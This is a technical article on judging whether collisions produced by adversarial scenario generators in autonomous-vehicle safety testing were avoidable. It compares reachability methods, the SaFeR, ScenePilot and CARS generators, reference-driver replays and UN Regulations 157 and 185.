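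The engineer still has to define "clear". If passing takes 4 s and an oncoming car drives at 20 m/s, the two cars together cover 120 m in that time. A formula that counted the road as clear with the oncoming car 100 m away would permit a head-on crash.

### What the choice of formula leaves open

Once the formula and its thresholds are fixed, anyone who applies them to the same trajectory gets the same verdict, and a program can check millions of runs. Anyone who disputes the verdict is then disputing the formula. To measure how much the wording matters, Chang and colleagues compared their Rulebook with people's choices between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios. It agreed with the majority about 81% of the time, close to the median individual annotator's 84%. They then changed one definition at a time. Scoring clearance by the sum instead of the worst moment altered only 6 of the Rulebook's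 preferences, but testing whether the car's centre, rather than its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road altered 69.

The cyclist case shows why the second change has more effect. A car 1.8 m wide that crosses the line by 0.8 m still has its centre 0.1 m inside its own lane, so it breaks the rule only if the rule is checked against the car's outline instead of its centre.

How violations are totalled can also change the comparison between two vehicles. Chang and colleagues give each broken rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of lower-ranking rules, so that breaking one rule outweighs breaking every rule ranked below it. They ran a simple path-following program and a learned one through scenarios based on real collision reports, without pedestrians or cyclists. The two programs broke at least one rule in almost the same share of runs, 99.3% for the path-following program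 and 96.5% for the learned one. The path-following program was clearly worse on the average weighted score, at 0.470 against 0.252, on a scale where 1 means that every rule was broken. Like a count of collisions, the weighted score does not measure harm, because it records only whether each rule was broken.

A more serious problem for adversarial testing is that most such formulas do not record who caused the breach. In one of the 92 scenarios, several pedestrians come close to the car. The default Rulebook ranks swerving to restore the clearance above holding course, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the breach. The same problem arises in the cut-in. A rule that the gap must always be at least 30 m has a robustness of −10 in case A and −22 in case B at the moment the adversary enters, before the tested vehicle could respond.

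## Whether any response could have avoided the collision

Nobody can reasonably fault a vehicle for a collision that no braking or steering could have prevented. An inevitable collision state is a state from which every response that the vehicle can physically make ends in a crash. In symbols, a state is inevitable if

for every u in U there is a time t with d(t) = 0,

where U is the set of all sequences of braking, accelerating and steering open to the vehicle, and d(t) is again the distance between the outlines. Every collision passes through such states, because a car one centimetre from impact can no longer do anything. What matters is when the vehicle entered the first of them.

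If the tested vehicle can brake at up to 8 m/s² and the adversary stays at 20 m/s, braking alone cannot prevent contact once the gap is below 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 m. A tested vehicle that does nothing reaches this gap 1.375 s after the adversary enters in case A, but after only 0.175 s in case B.

Steering can sometimes prevent a collision when it is too late to brake. To get past a car of its own width directly ahead, the tested vehicle has to move 1.8 m sideways, which takes 0.77 s at a lateral acceleration of 6 m/s². In the cut-in, the gap shrinks by 7.7 m in that time, which is more than braking needs, so braking remains possible for longer. If the car ahead is stationary and the tested vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, braking needs 56 m but steering needs only 23 m, provided the next lane is free. A test based only on braking would therefore count a collision as inevitable from 40 m, when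 a swerve could still prevent it.

### Reachable sets

A program can compute the reachable set, which contains all the states the vehicle could be in at a given moment, because it cannot try every response one by one. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues, 2021) does this on a half-metre grid. Starting from the vehicle's position, speed and direction, the program marks every cell that the vehicle can reach in the next half second. It discards the cells that are off the road or overlap with another road user, then repeats the step from those that remain. If any cell is left shortly after the time of the original crash, at least one safe path exists. If none is left, the collision was inevitable from the starting state, at least at the grid's resolution.

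The method as described checks for contact only at each half-second step. Two oncoming cars, each travelling at 25 m/s, come 25 m closer in that time, so they could pass through each other between checks. Ghodsi and colleagues tested motorway traffic, where closing speeds are lower and this matters less.

The calculation can also start from the collisions and work backwards. This is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. *SaFeR* uses a version in which h(s) is 16 if the two vehicles are within 0.3 m of each other and −1 otherwise. The value of a state is

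V(s) = minimum over driving policies of (maximum over time of h).

The maximum picks the worst moment of a run, and the minimum picks the driving policy whose worst moment is least bad. If V(s) is zero or less, some policy keeps the vehicles apart throughout the run. The states where this is true make up the largest feasible region, and a collision is inevitable from any state outside it.

### A fixed or an adapting adversary

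Whether a response could have avoided the collision also depends on what the adversary does while the tested vehicle responds. Ghodsi and colleagues' grid keeps everyone else on a fixed trajectory. Babikian, Ficsor and colleagues (2024), in *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions*, likewise make the other vehicles follow an assigned path and speed whatever the tested vehicle does. Ghodsi and colleagues also built a version in which the others react to each response, but it was slow and used too much memory.

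Assuming that the other vehicle follows a fixed trajectory can cause errors in both directions. A swerve into the next lane counts as an escape even if the other driver would have swerved the same way, and a collision counts as inevitable even if the other driver would have seen it coming and braked.

The alternative is to assume the adversary does the worst it can. Suppose the adversary in case A brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as it enters, and the tested vehicle immediately does the same. The closing speed stays at 10 m/s and the cars collide after 2.0 s. The tested vehicle would have needed a gap of 30²/16 − 20²/16 = 31 m. The collision in case A is therefore easy to avoid if the adversary holds its speed, but braking cannot prevent it if the adversary brakes this hard.

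The model predictive instantaneous safety metric (MPrISM), one of the 33 measures that Singh and colleagues compared, expresses this worst case as a time. It is the time until the two vehicles would collide if the adversary did whatever caused a collision soonest and the tested vehicle did whatever best avoided it. The calculation covers only a set period ahead. Singh and colleagues note that MPrISM and TTC are both times but have different ranges of possible values.

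The table applies the idea to a single lane, without steering. The tested vehicle can brake at 6 m/s² and the adversary at 8 m/s².

| Situation | TTC | Worst-case time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | 2.0 s | 1.71 s |
| Case B | 0.8 s | 0.74 s |
| Two cars 5 m apart, both at 30 m/s | infinite | 2.24 s |

The worst-case time detects the danger of following too closely, which TTC misses, but it is sensitive to the braking limits. If both cars could brake at 8 m/s², the cut-ins would have the same values as under TTC, and the two cars 5 m apart would never collide. A low value means that the adversary could force a crash, but so could many drivers in dense traffic who have no intention of doing so.

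### When the clock starts

In case B, braking the instant the adversary crosses the line would prevent the collision, but braking 0.75 s later would not. A tester could start counting the 0.75 s earlier, though, because the adversary was visible before it crossed the line. The table uses the sideways drift of 1 m/s and the lane and car widths from the RSS example, with the adversary starting in the middle of its lane.

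| Clock starts | Delay | Gap when braking starts | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| when the adversary begins to drift, 0.85 s before it crosses the line | 0.75 s | 9.0 m | 5.6 m/s² |
| when the sideways distance becomes unsafe under RSS, about 0.4 s before | 0.75 s | 4.3 m | 12 m/s² |
| when it crosses the line | 0.75 s | 0.5 m | 100 m/s² |
| when it crosses the line | none | 8.0 m | 6.25 m/s² |

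The adversary's trajectory is the same in all four rows, yet the collision is avoidable in only two of them. Timing from the earliest starting moment gives the tested vehicle enough time, but the adversary has only just begun to drift then and might just be wobbling in its lane. A report that calls a collision unavoidable has to state the assumed starting moment and delay.

### How scenario generators test for a way out

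Ghazal and colleagues check each collision in Teach-to-Crash after it has happened. They sample the last 2 s before impact and call the collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the tested vehicle had at least 5 m of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead of more than

v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres,

where v is its speed. In case A this requires 900/13 + 1.5 = 70.7 m, and the gap is 20 m. Without 5 m of free space to the side, the collision counts as unavoidable, although braking at 2.5 m/s² would prevent it. The formula gives the distance needed to stop completely, so it treats a car moving at 20 m/s like a wall. With the closing speed of 10 m/s in place of v, the required distance would be 9.2 m.

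The 2 s window can even reverse the order of the two cases. If the tested vehicle never brakes, the crash in case A comes 2.0 s after the adversary enters the lane, so the adversary is in the lane for the whole window. In case B the crash comes 0.8 s after the adversary enters, so the lane is empty for the first 1.2 s of the window. If "clear distance ahead" refers to that lane, the formula classifies case B as avoidable and case A as unavoidable.

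The condition on free space to the side is also too easy to meet. It holds even if the space exists only in the last tenth of a second before the collision, when a car accelerating sideways at 6 m/s² moves 3 cm.

| Tested vehicle | Teach-to-Crash | ChatScene | PAFOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA autopilot, 60 mph | 39.80% | 23.56% | 30.91% |
| CARLA autopilot, 48 mph | 80.27% | 78.65% | 30.80% |
| Learned controller (TransFuser), 60 mph policy | 84.06% | not tested | not tested |

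These are the shares of collisions that passed the check, for Teach-to-Crash and the two generators that Ghazal and colleagues compared it with. Lowering the speed from 60 to 48 mph cuts the required clear distance from 57 to 37 m, which probably explains part of the rise in the first two columns. It cannot explain everything, since PAFOT's share did not change. Teach-to-Crash also had an advantage, because its instructions specify avoidable collisions and its language models receive the results of the check for earlier runs. The comparison therefore shows that the search can satisfy this check, but not that a vehicle could have avoided the collision.

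*SaFeR* applies its test while the adversary is choosing its next action. At each step, a traffic model ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning by probability, and the adversary considers the top 20. Among those that leave the tested vehicle inside the largest feasible region, where it can still avoid a collision, the adversary picks the one that brings the two vehicles closest together. If none of the 20 does, it picks the one with the lowest V.

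Computing V exactly would require trying many driving policies, so a neural network estimates it from 300,000 simulated interactions. The formula takes the minimum only over the tested vehicle's driving, and the adversary's behaviour comes from the training data. A vehicle could therefore escape from a state inside the region if the adversary behaves roughly like those in the data. This does not assume that the adversary follows a fixed trajectory or behaves in the worst possible way.

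The evaluation used 1,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The tested vehicle replayed its recorded path in one phase and used a reactive learned planner in the other.

| Generator | Collisions with the replayed vehicle | Scenarios the planner solved |
|---|---|---|
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| SaFeR without the feasible region | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| Adv-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |

Adding the region lowered the collision rate by 6.6 percentage points and raised the share of solved scenarios by 33.8 points. Since solving a scenario proves that a way out existed, this is good evidence that the constraint leaves more room to escape. But a planner can crash even when a way out exists, so the results don't establish the paper's conclusion that most of Adv-BMT's collisions are theoretically unavoidable. When the adversary was limited to its 10 most probable actions, it hit the replayed vehicle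 in only 20.3% of scenarios, yet the planner still failed in 9.9%, and some of those failures were probably due to the planner itself.

ScenePilot looks for scenarios close to the limit. Ruan and colleagues want collisions that are physically avoidable but that the tested vehicle fails to avoid. Their feasibility score σ compares the clearance along and across the road with the braking distances described in the section on RSS, and adds a credit for the sideways distance that the vehicles could gain before impact:

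σ = 1 − √(x² + y²),

where x and y are the remaining shortfalls along and across the road, as fractions of the distance needed. A negative score is meant to show that no combination of braking and steering would help.

The score is stricter than that, because Ruan and colleagues assume that the tested vehicle can brake at up to 3.0 m/s² and the adversary at up to 4.0 m/s², and that the adversary may brake at once. In case A the required gap is then 900/6 − 400/8 = 100 m, so x is 0.8. With the adversary directly ahead and no longer moving sideways, y is at least 1 and σ is at most −0.28. The scenario therefore counts as physically infeasible, although the tested vehicle could brake at 2.5 m/s², within its assumed limit, and avoid an adversary that holds its speed. In cases like this, using the score discards useful scenarios. The sideways credit can also make an unavoidable collision count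 as avoidable, because it does not depend on whether the space beside the vehicle is free.

The adversary learns from σ and from a network that estimates the risk of a collision. When σ falls below a threshold or is about to, training pushes the adversary back towards feasible behaviour. Otherwise, it pushes the adversary towards higher risk. The threshold rises from 0 to 0.35 during training. In the scenarios for which Ruan and colleagues give figures, 37.6% of runs ended in a collision when the threshold was between 0 and 0.1, 7.0% when it was between 0.3 and 0.35, and none when it was 0.35, so most failures were near the physical limit, at least as measured by σ.

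Across eight types of scenario, ScenePilot's collision rate was 89.3%, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the next best generator. Both rates depend a good deal on the vehicles tested. The three learned controllers receive only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, the speed, the rate of turn and whether a vehicle is in front. Ruan and colleagues also kept only the ten most dangerous of 3,000 runs on each route. In a separate test with left turns, ScenePilot's scenarios caused collisions in 11% of runs with CARLA's autopilot and 16% with TransFuser, but 77% with a rule-based driver.

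In the reported comparison, fewer moments were physically infeasible in ScenePilot's scenarios than in ChatScene's. The comparison excludes the last 0.8 s before each collision because a crash is unavoidable by then. In case B, that would exclude everything after the adversary enters.

A retraining experiment gives better evidence than σ of whether a collision could have been avoided. One controller crashed in 85.4% of test scenarios on routes not used in training. Its crash rate fell to 7.2% after retraining on ScenePilot's scenarios and to 13.4% after retraining on ChatScene's. Getting through a scenario without crashing shows that the collision was avoidable, unless the controller merely learned to stop before meeting the adversary. Ruan and colleagues guarded against this only by requiring the controller to complete more than 30% of the route.

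### Ranking scenarios by how hard they are to avoid

A yes-or-no answer does not distinguish a collision that gentle braking would prevent from one with only a single narrow safe path. Ghodsi and colleagues therefore used their grid to rank scenarios by difficulty. They counted the safe paths, measured how narrow they are, and calculated the share of paths on the road that end in a collision. They also calculated the average and smallest effort needed to follow a safe path, where effort is the total amount of steering and acceleration. For scenarios with a crash, they added the critical time, which is how long before impact the vehicle has to act.

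In the cut-in, with braking at 8 m/s², the critical time is 10/(2 × 8) = 0.625 s in both cases, or 1.0 s when rounded up to the next half-second step. The critical time doesn't separate A from B because it leaves out how long the vehicle had before that point, which was 1.375 s in case A and 0.175 s in case B.

The overall score is the sum of the measures after each is rescaled to its range across the set of scenarios, so a scenario's score can change when others are added. The smallest effort is easier to interpret than the average effort, which was high both for the hardest scenarios, where every escape is complicated, and for the easiest, where the many safe paths include needlessly complicated ones.

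The abstract claims a strong correlation between the measures and human intuition. The paper supports this by discussing three scenarios, scored 1.68, 2.58 and 3.61, whose order looks right to the researchers. They did not ask anyone to rate the scenarios, so the paper does not test the claim.

### Perfect foresight

Of the 630 simulated runs in the same study, 208 ended in a collision, and Ghodsi and colleagues estimate that an ideal vehicle could have avoided more than 90% of these by acting about 2 s before impact. Their program, like STRIVE's solution check, searches for an escape using the other vehicles' complete trajectories, including their future movements. In one example, two cars accelerate towards the tested vehicle from behind, and it has to change lane at the very beginning to get away, before a driver could know that neither car would brake.

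With enough foresight, almost any collision is avoidable. In the earlier head-on example, the two cars were 190 m apart three seconds before the oncoming driver began to drift. The tested vehicle would have been safe if it had pulled onto the verge then, but no driver does that for every oncoming car. The vehicle should therefore not be faulted merely because some action would have avoided the collision.

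Showing that no response could have avoided the collision is stronger evidence in the vehicle's favour, but it covers only what happened after the adversary entered. In case B, the tested vehicle was travelling at 30 m/s, and the collision was inevitable from that moment. At 25 m/s, it would have closed the gap at only 5 m/s and, after a delay of 0.75 s, could have avoided the collision by braking at 2.9 m/s². If the speed limit was 25 m/s, the collision was therefore inevitable only because the tested vehicle was speeding.

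## Whether a competent and careful driver would have avoided it

A fairer standard than perfect foresight is a good driver who has to react to the danger as it develops. The tester replays the encounter in simulation with the adversary on exactly the same trajectory, but with a reference driver in control of the tested vehicle. In the test that Xiao and colleagues use, a collision is attributable to the tested vehicle if

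C(tested vehicle) = 1 and C(reference driver) = 0,

where C is 1 for a run that ends in a collision and 0 for one that does not. If the reference driver crashes too, the collision is weak evidence of a fault.

The verdict depends on when the reference driver notices the adversary, how long the driver takes to react and how hard the driver brakes. A United Nations regulation on motorway driving gives values for all three.

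### Regulation 157 and its rule for cut-ins

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane for long periods without input from the driver. They may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original 2021 version limited them to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h, so the cut-in at 108 km/h is within the limit.

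The regulation's main safety requirement is that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". For cut-ins, the 2021 version made this more specific. The system has to avoid the collision if the TTC, when the other car enters the lane, satisfies

TTC > (v₁ − v₂) / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

provided that the other car keeps its speed and its sideways movement was visible for a minimum time beforehand. The first term is the TTC at which steady braking at 6 m/s² would just prevent contact. The other 0.35 s allows for a short delay before full braking.

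If the same formula applies at the higher speeds allowed since 2023, the limit in the example is 10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18 s, or a gap of 11.8 m. Case A has a TTC of 2.0 s, so the tested vehicle must avoid the collision. Case B has a TTC of 0.8 s, so the rule does not require the vehicle to avoid it. Under the basic rules of RSS, only the adversary would be responsible for a crash in case A, but the UN rule counts it as a failure of the tested vehicle even though the adversary created the danger.

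Another part of the regulation makes a late response in case A harder to excuse. It defines an imminent collision risk as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avert, and reserves emergency manoeuvres for that situation. Case B meets the definition as soon as the adversary enters. In case A, a tested vehicle that does nothing has a full second before the gap shrinks to 10 m and the risk becomes imminent. Under the regulation, the system should also anticipate vehicles cutting in, so it should use that second to slow down.

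Because a formula cannot cover every kind of encounter, the 2021 text, which the legal research site Lexploria reproduces, requires the system to do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could in conditions the text does not specify. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a study in the European Commission's research repository, the regulation provides two driver models for separating preventable from unpreventable scenarios in three types of motorway event.

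### The Fuzzy Safety Model

One of these models is the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM). Many driver models switch from no braking to full braking when the gap falls below a limit. The FSM instead grades the danger from 0 to 1 and brakes accordingly. For a gap d, the grade is

μ = (d_safe − d) / (d_safe − d_unsafe),

cut off at 0 and 1. The model calculates two such grades. The proactive grade, PFS, measures whether the tested vehicle could still stop if the car ahead braked hard. The critical grade, CFS, measures whether the two will collide if they continue as they are now. The reference driver then brakes at

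- 4 × PFS m/s², if CFS is 0;
- 4 + 2 × CFS m/s², if CFS is above 0.

Xiao and colleagues list the values they took from the regulation.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.75 s |
| Comfortable braking | 4 m/s² |
| Hardest braking | 6 m/s² |
| Hardest braking expected of the car ahead | 7 m/s² |
| Distance to keep at standstill | 2 m |
| Rate at which braking builds up | 12.65 m/s³ |

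When another car is moving across, the model first checks whether that car would reach the tested vehicle's path before the tested vehicle has passed it. With the 1 m/s sideways drift used earlier, and distances measured between the cars' outlines, this check detects a risk as soon as the drift begins, 0.85 s before the adversary crosses the line. Braking therefore starts 0.1 s before the crossing.

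In case A, the gap is then 21 m. PFS is 1 because the tested vehicle could not stop in time if the adversary braked hard. CFS is 0 because comfortable braking is enough as long as the adversary keeps its speed. The reference driver brakes at 4 m/s² and avoids the adversary with 6.9 m to spare. In case B, the gap is only 9 m. The reference driver's braking takes almost half a second to reach 6 m/s² and needs 10.7 m in all, so the driver hits the adversary at about 4.4 m/s. A crash is therefore attributable to the tested vehicle in A but not in B, which agrees with the formula for cut-ins.

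The formula and the FSM can give different results. In this example, if the adversary leaves a gap of 10.5 m, the FSM avoids a collision that the system would not have to avoid under the formula. The FSM has the advantage here of detecting the drift early.

### Foreseeable and preventable collisions

Regulation 157 also requires a collision to be reasonably foreseeable before the system has to avoid it. In *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, Erwin de Gelder and Olaf Op den Camp of the Dutch research organisation TNO put numbers on both words. They call a range of scenarios foreseeable if a vehicle meets scenarios outside it no more often than a chosen rate ε:

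(encounters per hour) × P(outside the range) = ε.

Their data come from 20 experienced drivers who each drove a 50 km route six times. In 63 hours they met 297 cut-ins, or 4.71 per hour. The researchers fitted a smooth probability distribution to the gap, the recording vehicle's speed and the ratio of the other car's speed to the recording vehicle's. They also tried extreme value theory, which estimates rare values from the tail of the data, on the speed ratio alone.

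| ε | Smallest foreseeable gap | Lowest foreseeable speed ratio | Lowest ratio by extreme value theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per hour | 3.14 m | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 per hour | 0.90 m | 0.10 | 0.42 |

The adversary in cases A and B drives at 0.67 times the tested vehicle's speed. Neither cut-in is foreseeable at the first threshold, even though both gaps are well within the range, but both are foreseeable at the second. Even the easily avoidable crash in case A can therefore be excused, depending on the choice of ε.

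De Gelder and Op den Camp chose both thresholds for illustration and suggest much lower ones for a large fleet. At 0.01 per hour, a fleet that drives a million hours a year would meet about 10,000 cut-ins a year outside the foreseeable range. But a lower threshold needs more data. Their rule of thumb is that a threshold of ε per hour needs about 1/ε hours of recordings. The second threshold, 0.01, would need about 100 hours, and they had 63.

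They call a collision "preventable" if a simulated driver avoids it more than half the time. The driver can brake at up to 6 m/s², and its reaction time varies around a mean of 0.92 s, so it may crash in some runs of a scenario and not in others. For example, when a leading car loses 85% of its speed at an average of 5 m/s², the collision is preventable if the car started at 10 or 20 m/s, but not if it started at 30 m/s or more.

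In case A, a driver who brakes at 6 m/s² has to start within 1.17 s of the adversary's entry to avoid the collision. About 83% of the reaction times in the model are short enough, so the collision counts as preventable. In case B, even braking immediately at 6 m/s² would not prevent the collision. The FSM classifies both cases the same way. If the definition required drivers to succeed 90% of the time, case A would count as unpreventable too.

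The other way to judge whether a crash was "preventable" is to compare crash rates over a whole category of scenarios. The simulated driver crashed in 24 of 10,000 cut-ins (0.24%). A more efficient method, which samples dangerous cases more often and corrects for the oversampling, gave a probability of 0.206%. De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest that an autonomous vehicle may count as safer than a skilled and attentive human if it has a lower collision probability in every relevant category.

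That benchmark looks far too lenient. At 4.71 cut-ins an hour, a 0.206% chance of crashing in each means one crash every 103 hours. Leading cars braked more often, 20.6 times an hour, and the simulated driver crashed in 0.078% of those cases. Together, the two would cause a crash every 39 hours, or roughly every 3,700 km at the average speed of the recordings. No competent and careful driver crashes that often. The smoothed distribution may contain too many extreme encounters, and the simulated driver cannot steer to avoid a crash. De Gelder and Op den Camp present the driver model as a proof of concept and call for evidence that its results are realistic before anyone uses it to judge real vehicles.

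### CARS: searching for attributable collisions

Xiao and colleagues designed CARS (Context-Aware, Responsibility-attributed Scenario generation) to find avoidable collisions. It applies the replay test to whole sets of generated crashes.

CARS first decides which road user should be the adversary. Every tenth of a second, a classifier scores each nearby vehicle on 13 quantities, including its distance, closing speed and TTC. A vehicle replaces the current adversary only after scoring highest five times in a row, which prevents the role from switching back and forth. The adversary changed in 12% to 16% of runs.

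Xiao and colleagues then use a diffusion model, trained on recorded traffic, that converts random noise into a sequence of accelerations and turns for the adversary in many small steps. For each action, the model predicts a mixture of eight bell curves rather than one, so it can represent distinct options, such as braking or steering, without averaging them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the adversary to cause collisions while the tested vehicle reacts to it.

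The main evaluation tested a research planner, also built on a diffusion model, in urban scenes from nuScenes. CARS produced 408 collisions, and Xiao and colleagues replayed each with three reference drivers: the FSM, a model based on RSS, and a Japanese model of a competent and careful driver. They did the same for the collisions of other generators, then used the trained adversary on Chinese motorways and a German roundabout without further training. The table shows the share of collisions that each reference driver avoided. The collision counts in every row except the first are calculated from the published shares and numbers of avoided collisions.

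| Generator and setting | Collisions | FSM | Japanese model | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARS, urban | 408 | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| CARS with one bell curve, urban | about 62 | 45.2% | 35.5% | 53.2% |
| STRIVE, urban | about 410 | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| SafeSim, urban | about 29 | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Bezier-CAT, urban | about 570 | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| CARS, Chinese motorways | about 470 | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
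| CARS, German roundabout | about 930 | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

All three reference drivers avoided 73.8% of the urban CARS collisions, and none of them avoided 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether the tested vehicle is judged to have failed depends on which reference driver the tester chose. Xiao and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting such disagreements instead of hiding them in a single failure rate. None of the three drivers is always the most lenient standard, since the Japanese model avoided the fewest CARS collisions but the most Bezier-CAT ones.

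Few of the attributable CARS collisions were hard to avoid. Xiao and colleagues grade each attributable collision by the FSM's response. By this measure, 35.6% were easy, with a PFS of at most 0.85, which corresponds to braking at no more than 3.4 m/s². Another 57.2% were of medium difficulty, and only 7.2% were hard, with a CFS of at least 0.9 and braking of 5.8 m/s² or more. STRIVE produced few attributable collisions, but 73.3% of them were hard. A vehicle that crashes when gentle braking would have prevented it has an obvious fault, so the easy collisions are strong evidence against this planner. They are weaker evidence of how CARS would perform against a better planner, which would avoid many of them.

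CARS does not depend entirely on the planner it trained against. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the planner with two others, the FSM still avoided 87.8% and 86.0% of the collisions. However, all three planners were research programs, and the study did not include a commercial system.

### Does CARS optimise for attribution?

Xiao and colleagues describe CARS as optimising the adversary for collisions whose responsibility lies with the tested vehicle. The reward they print has a different content:

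reward = progress towards the tested vehicle + sideways closeness + sideways closing + collision bonus − time penalty,

with weights on the first three terms. None of these terms depends on a reference driver. An unavoidable collision earns the same bonus as an avoidable one, and the FSM comes in only when the researchers check the results afterwards.

The high attribution rate therefore has another cause. The version of CARS with one bell curve reached only 45.2%, although the researchers report no change to the reward. Its adversary also stayed within physical limits in only 25.0% of attributable collisions, compared with 97.2% for full CARS. The adversary in full CARS approaches smoothly and steadily, which probably gives the reference driver time to react. This is useful, but a search that rewarded attribution directly might find different collisions, including harder ones that the reference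 driver could barely avoid.

Xiao and colleagues tested their own method, and some of the comparisons are weak. SafeSim's 44.8% is based on 13 avoided collisions out of about 29, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 62%. The researchers built Bezier-CAT themselves as a rule-based method inspired by an earlier generator called CAT, so its result does not show how CAT would have performed. The contrast with STRIVE is more reliable because it is very large and based on about 410 collisions. The reference drivers also come from outside the project, which limits how far the researchers could have adapted the standard to their method.

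### Limits of the replay

All three reference drivers can only brake. This matters most at the roundabout, where vehicles approach from the side and a small steering change may do more than braking. The fall to 57.5% could mean that CARS creates more unavoidable collisions there, or that the reference drivers lack the right response. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claims to conflicts along the direction of travel. Agreement between the three drivers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because none of them can avoid a collision when doing so requires steering.

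If braking alone avoids a collision, then some physically possible response avoids it. Xiao and colleagues conclude that 88.7% is a lower bound on the share of their collisions that were avoidable at all. This is valid only if the replay keeps the reference driver's braking within physical limits, and the printed method may not do so. It calculates the reference driver's speed as

v(t) = (recorded speed of the tested vehicle) − (speed lost through the reference driver's braking).

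If the tested vehicle braked during the original run, the replay keeps that braking and adds the reference driver's own. Suppose that in case B the tested vehicle starts braking at 4 m/s² at the same moment as the FSM. It needs 12.5 m to avoid the adversary but has only 9 m, so it crashes. In the replay, the FSM adds 4 to 6 m/s², which brings the total to 8 to 10 m/s² once the braking has built up, and avoids the collision. The test would then count the crash as the tested vehicle's failure, even though the FSM could not have avoided it within its own limit of 6 m/s². The replay also keeps any acceleration by the tested vehicle, which can cause the opposite error. Replacing the recorded speed with the reference driver's own speed from the moment it first responds would remove both errors.

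The adversary cannot react in the replay, which matters particularly for CARS. During the original run, the adversary keeps adjusting its path towards the tested vehicle. In the replay, it follows that same path even if the reference driver has slowed down and is no longer where the tested vehicle was. The replayed adversary may therefore be easier to avoid than the original one. A second test could let the adversary react to the reference driver and count the collisions. The fixed replay is still the right test of whether a particular crash was avoidable, because a reacting adversary would create a different encounter.

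### Regulation 185 and the global technical regulation

In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two instruments that apply the human standard to automated driving in general. They cover systems at Level 3 and above, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). At Level 3, drivers can stop watching the road but must take over when the system signals them to. The first instrument, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types under a 1958 treaty. GlobalAutoRegs documents list the second as Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a separate 1998 agreement.

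Regulation 185 is not yet binding. Under a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July 2026, the treaty's parties have six months to object. If no more than a fifth object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force the same day, probably around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected date roughly a month after the June vote, but the six-month objection period makes that impossible for Regulation 185.

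Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft requires a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Regulation 185 contains the same comparison. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* emphasise the manufacturer's safety management system, monitoring of vehicles in service and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Neither regulation relies mainly on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

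A manufacturer must therefore show that its system meets the human standard, but can largely choose how. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers have to explain how they determine and apply it, including any national differences. They may compare the system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour in another way or combine approaches, none of which is presumed to be better.

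This flexibility is practical because the FSM would be little help in judging a left turn across a cycle lane. But two manufacturers could reach opposite verdicts on the same crash by using different reference drivers, as would happen with 24% of the urban CARS collisions. To compare their safety cases, an authority will need each manufacturer to state its reference driver's reaction time, braking limit and ability to steer, and to show how changing these values affects the verdicts.

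Regulation 157 remains relevant for lane keeping systems. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt such a system from Regulation 157 only if the system is already approved under the new regulation.

### Whether the human standard is too lenient

One objection to the human standard is that it excuses crashes that a machine could prevent. A computer does not need 0.75 s to react to a car it is already tracking. If the tested vehicle in case B starts braking 0.1 s after the adversary enters, 7 m remain and it can avoid the collision by braking at 7.1 m/s², which many cars can do on a dry road. The FSM nevertheless crashes in case B, so a developer whose vehicle also crashes there could describe the collision as unpreventable and leave the software unchanged.

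Regulation 157 partly answers this, because its human standard is a minimum. The regulation also requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. In case B, this general duty could require hard braking if the road behind is clear, but not if a lorry is following closely. A crash would then always count as a failure in the encounters identified by the formula for cut-ins, while the general duty would cover others according to their circumstances. This reading is reasonable, but the general duty is harder to test because the requirement does not define "safely" numerically.

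Another reply is that introducing less capable vehicles earlier might still improve road safety overall. De Gelder and Op den Camp point out that it could take a long time to build a vehicle that prevents every collision a skilled human would prevent. The argument applies even more strongly to a requirement that vehicles avoid every collision a machine could avoid. But it holds only if the earlier vehicles are safer than the drivers they replace, and comparing them with a benchmark that crashes every 39 hours could not establish that.

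The human standard is a defensible pass mark because a developer can reasonably be expected to meet it now and it does not change with every new sensor. However, it is a poor guide to what the developer should improve next. To find that out, the tester can repeat the replay with a faster reference driver, such as one with a delay of 0.1 s and braking of up to 8 m/s². Both drivers avoid a collision in case A, but only the faster one does in case B. With a gap of 5 m, neither would, because even the faster driver would need to brake at 12.5 m/s². The tester would then report a crash in case B as one that better software could prevent, but would not count it as a failure to drive like a competent human.

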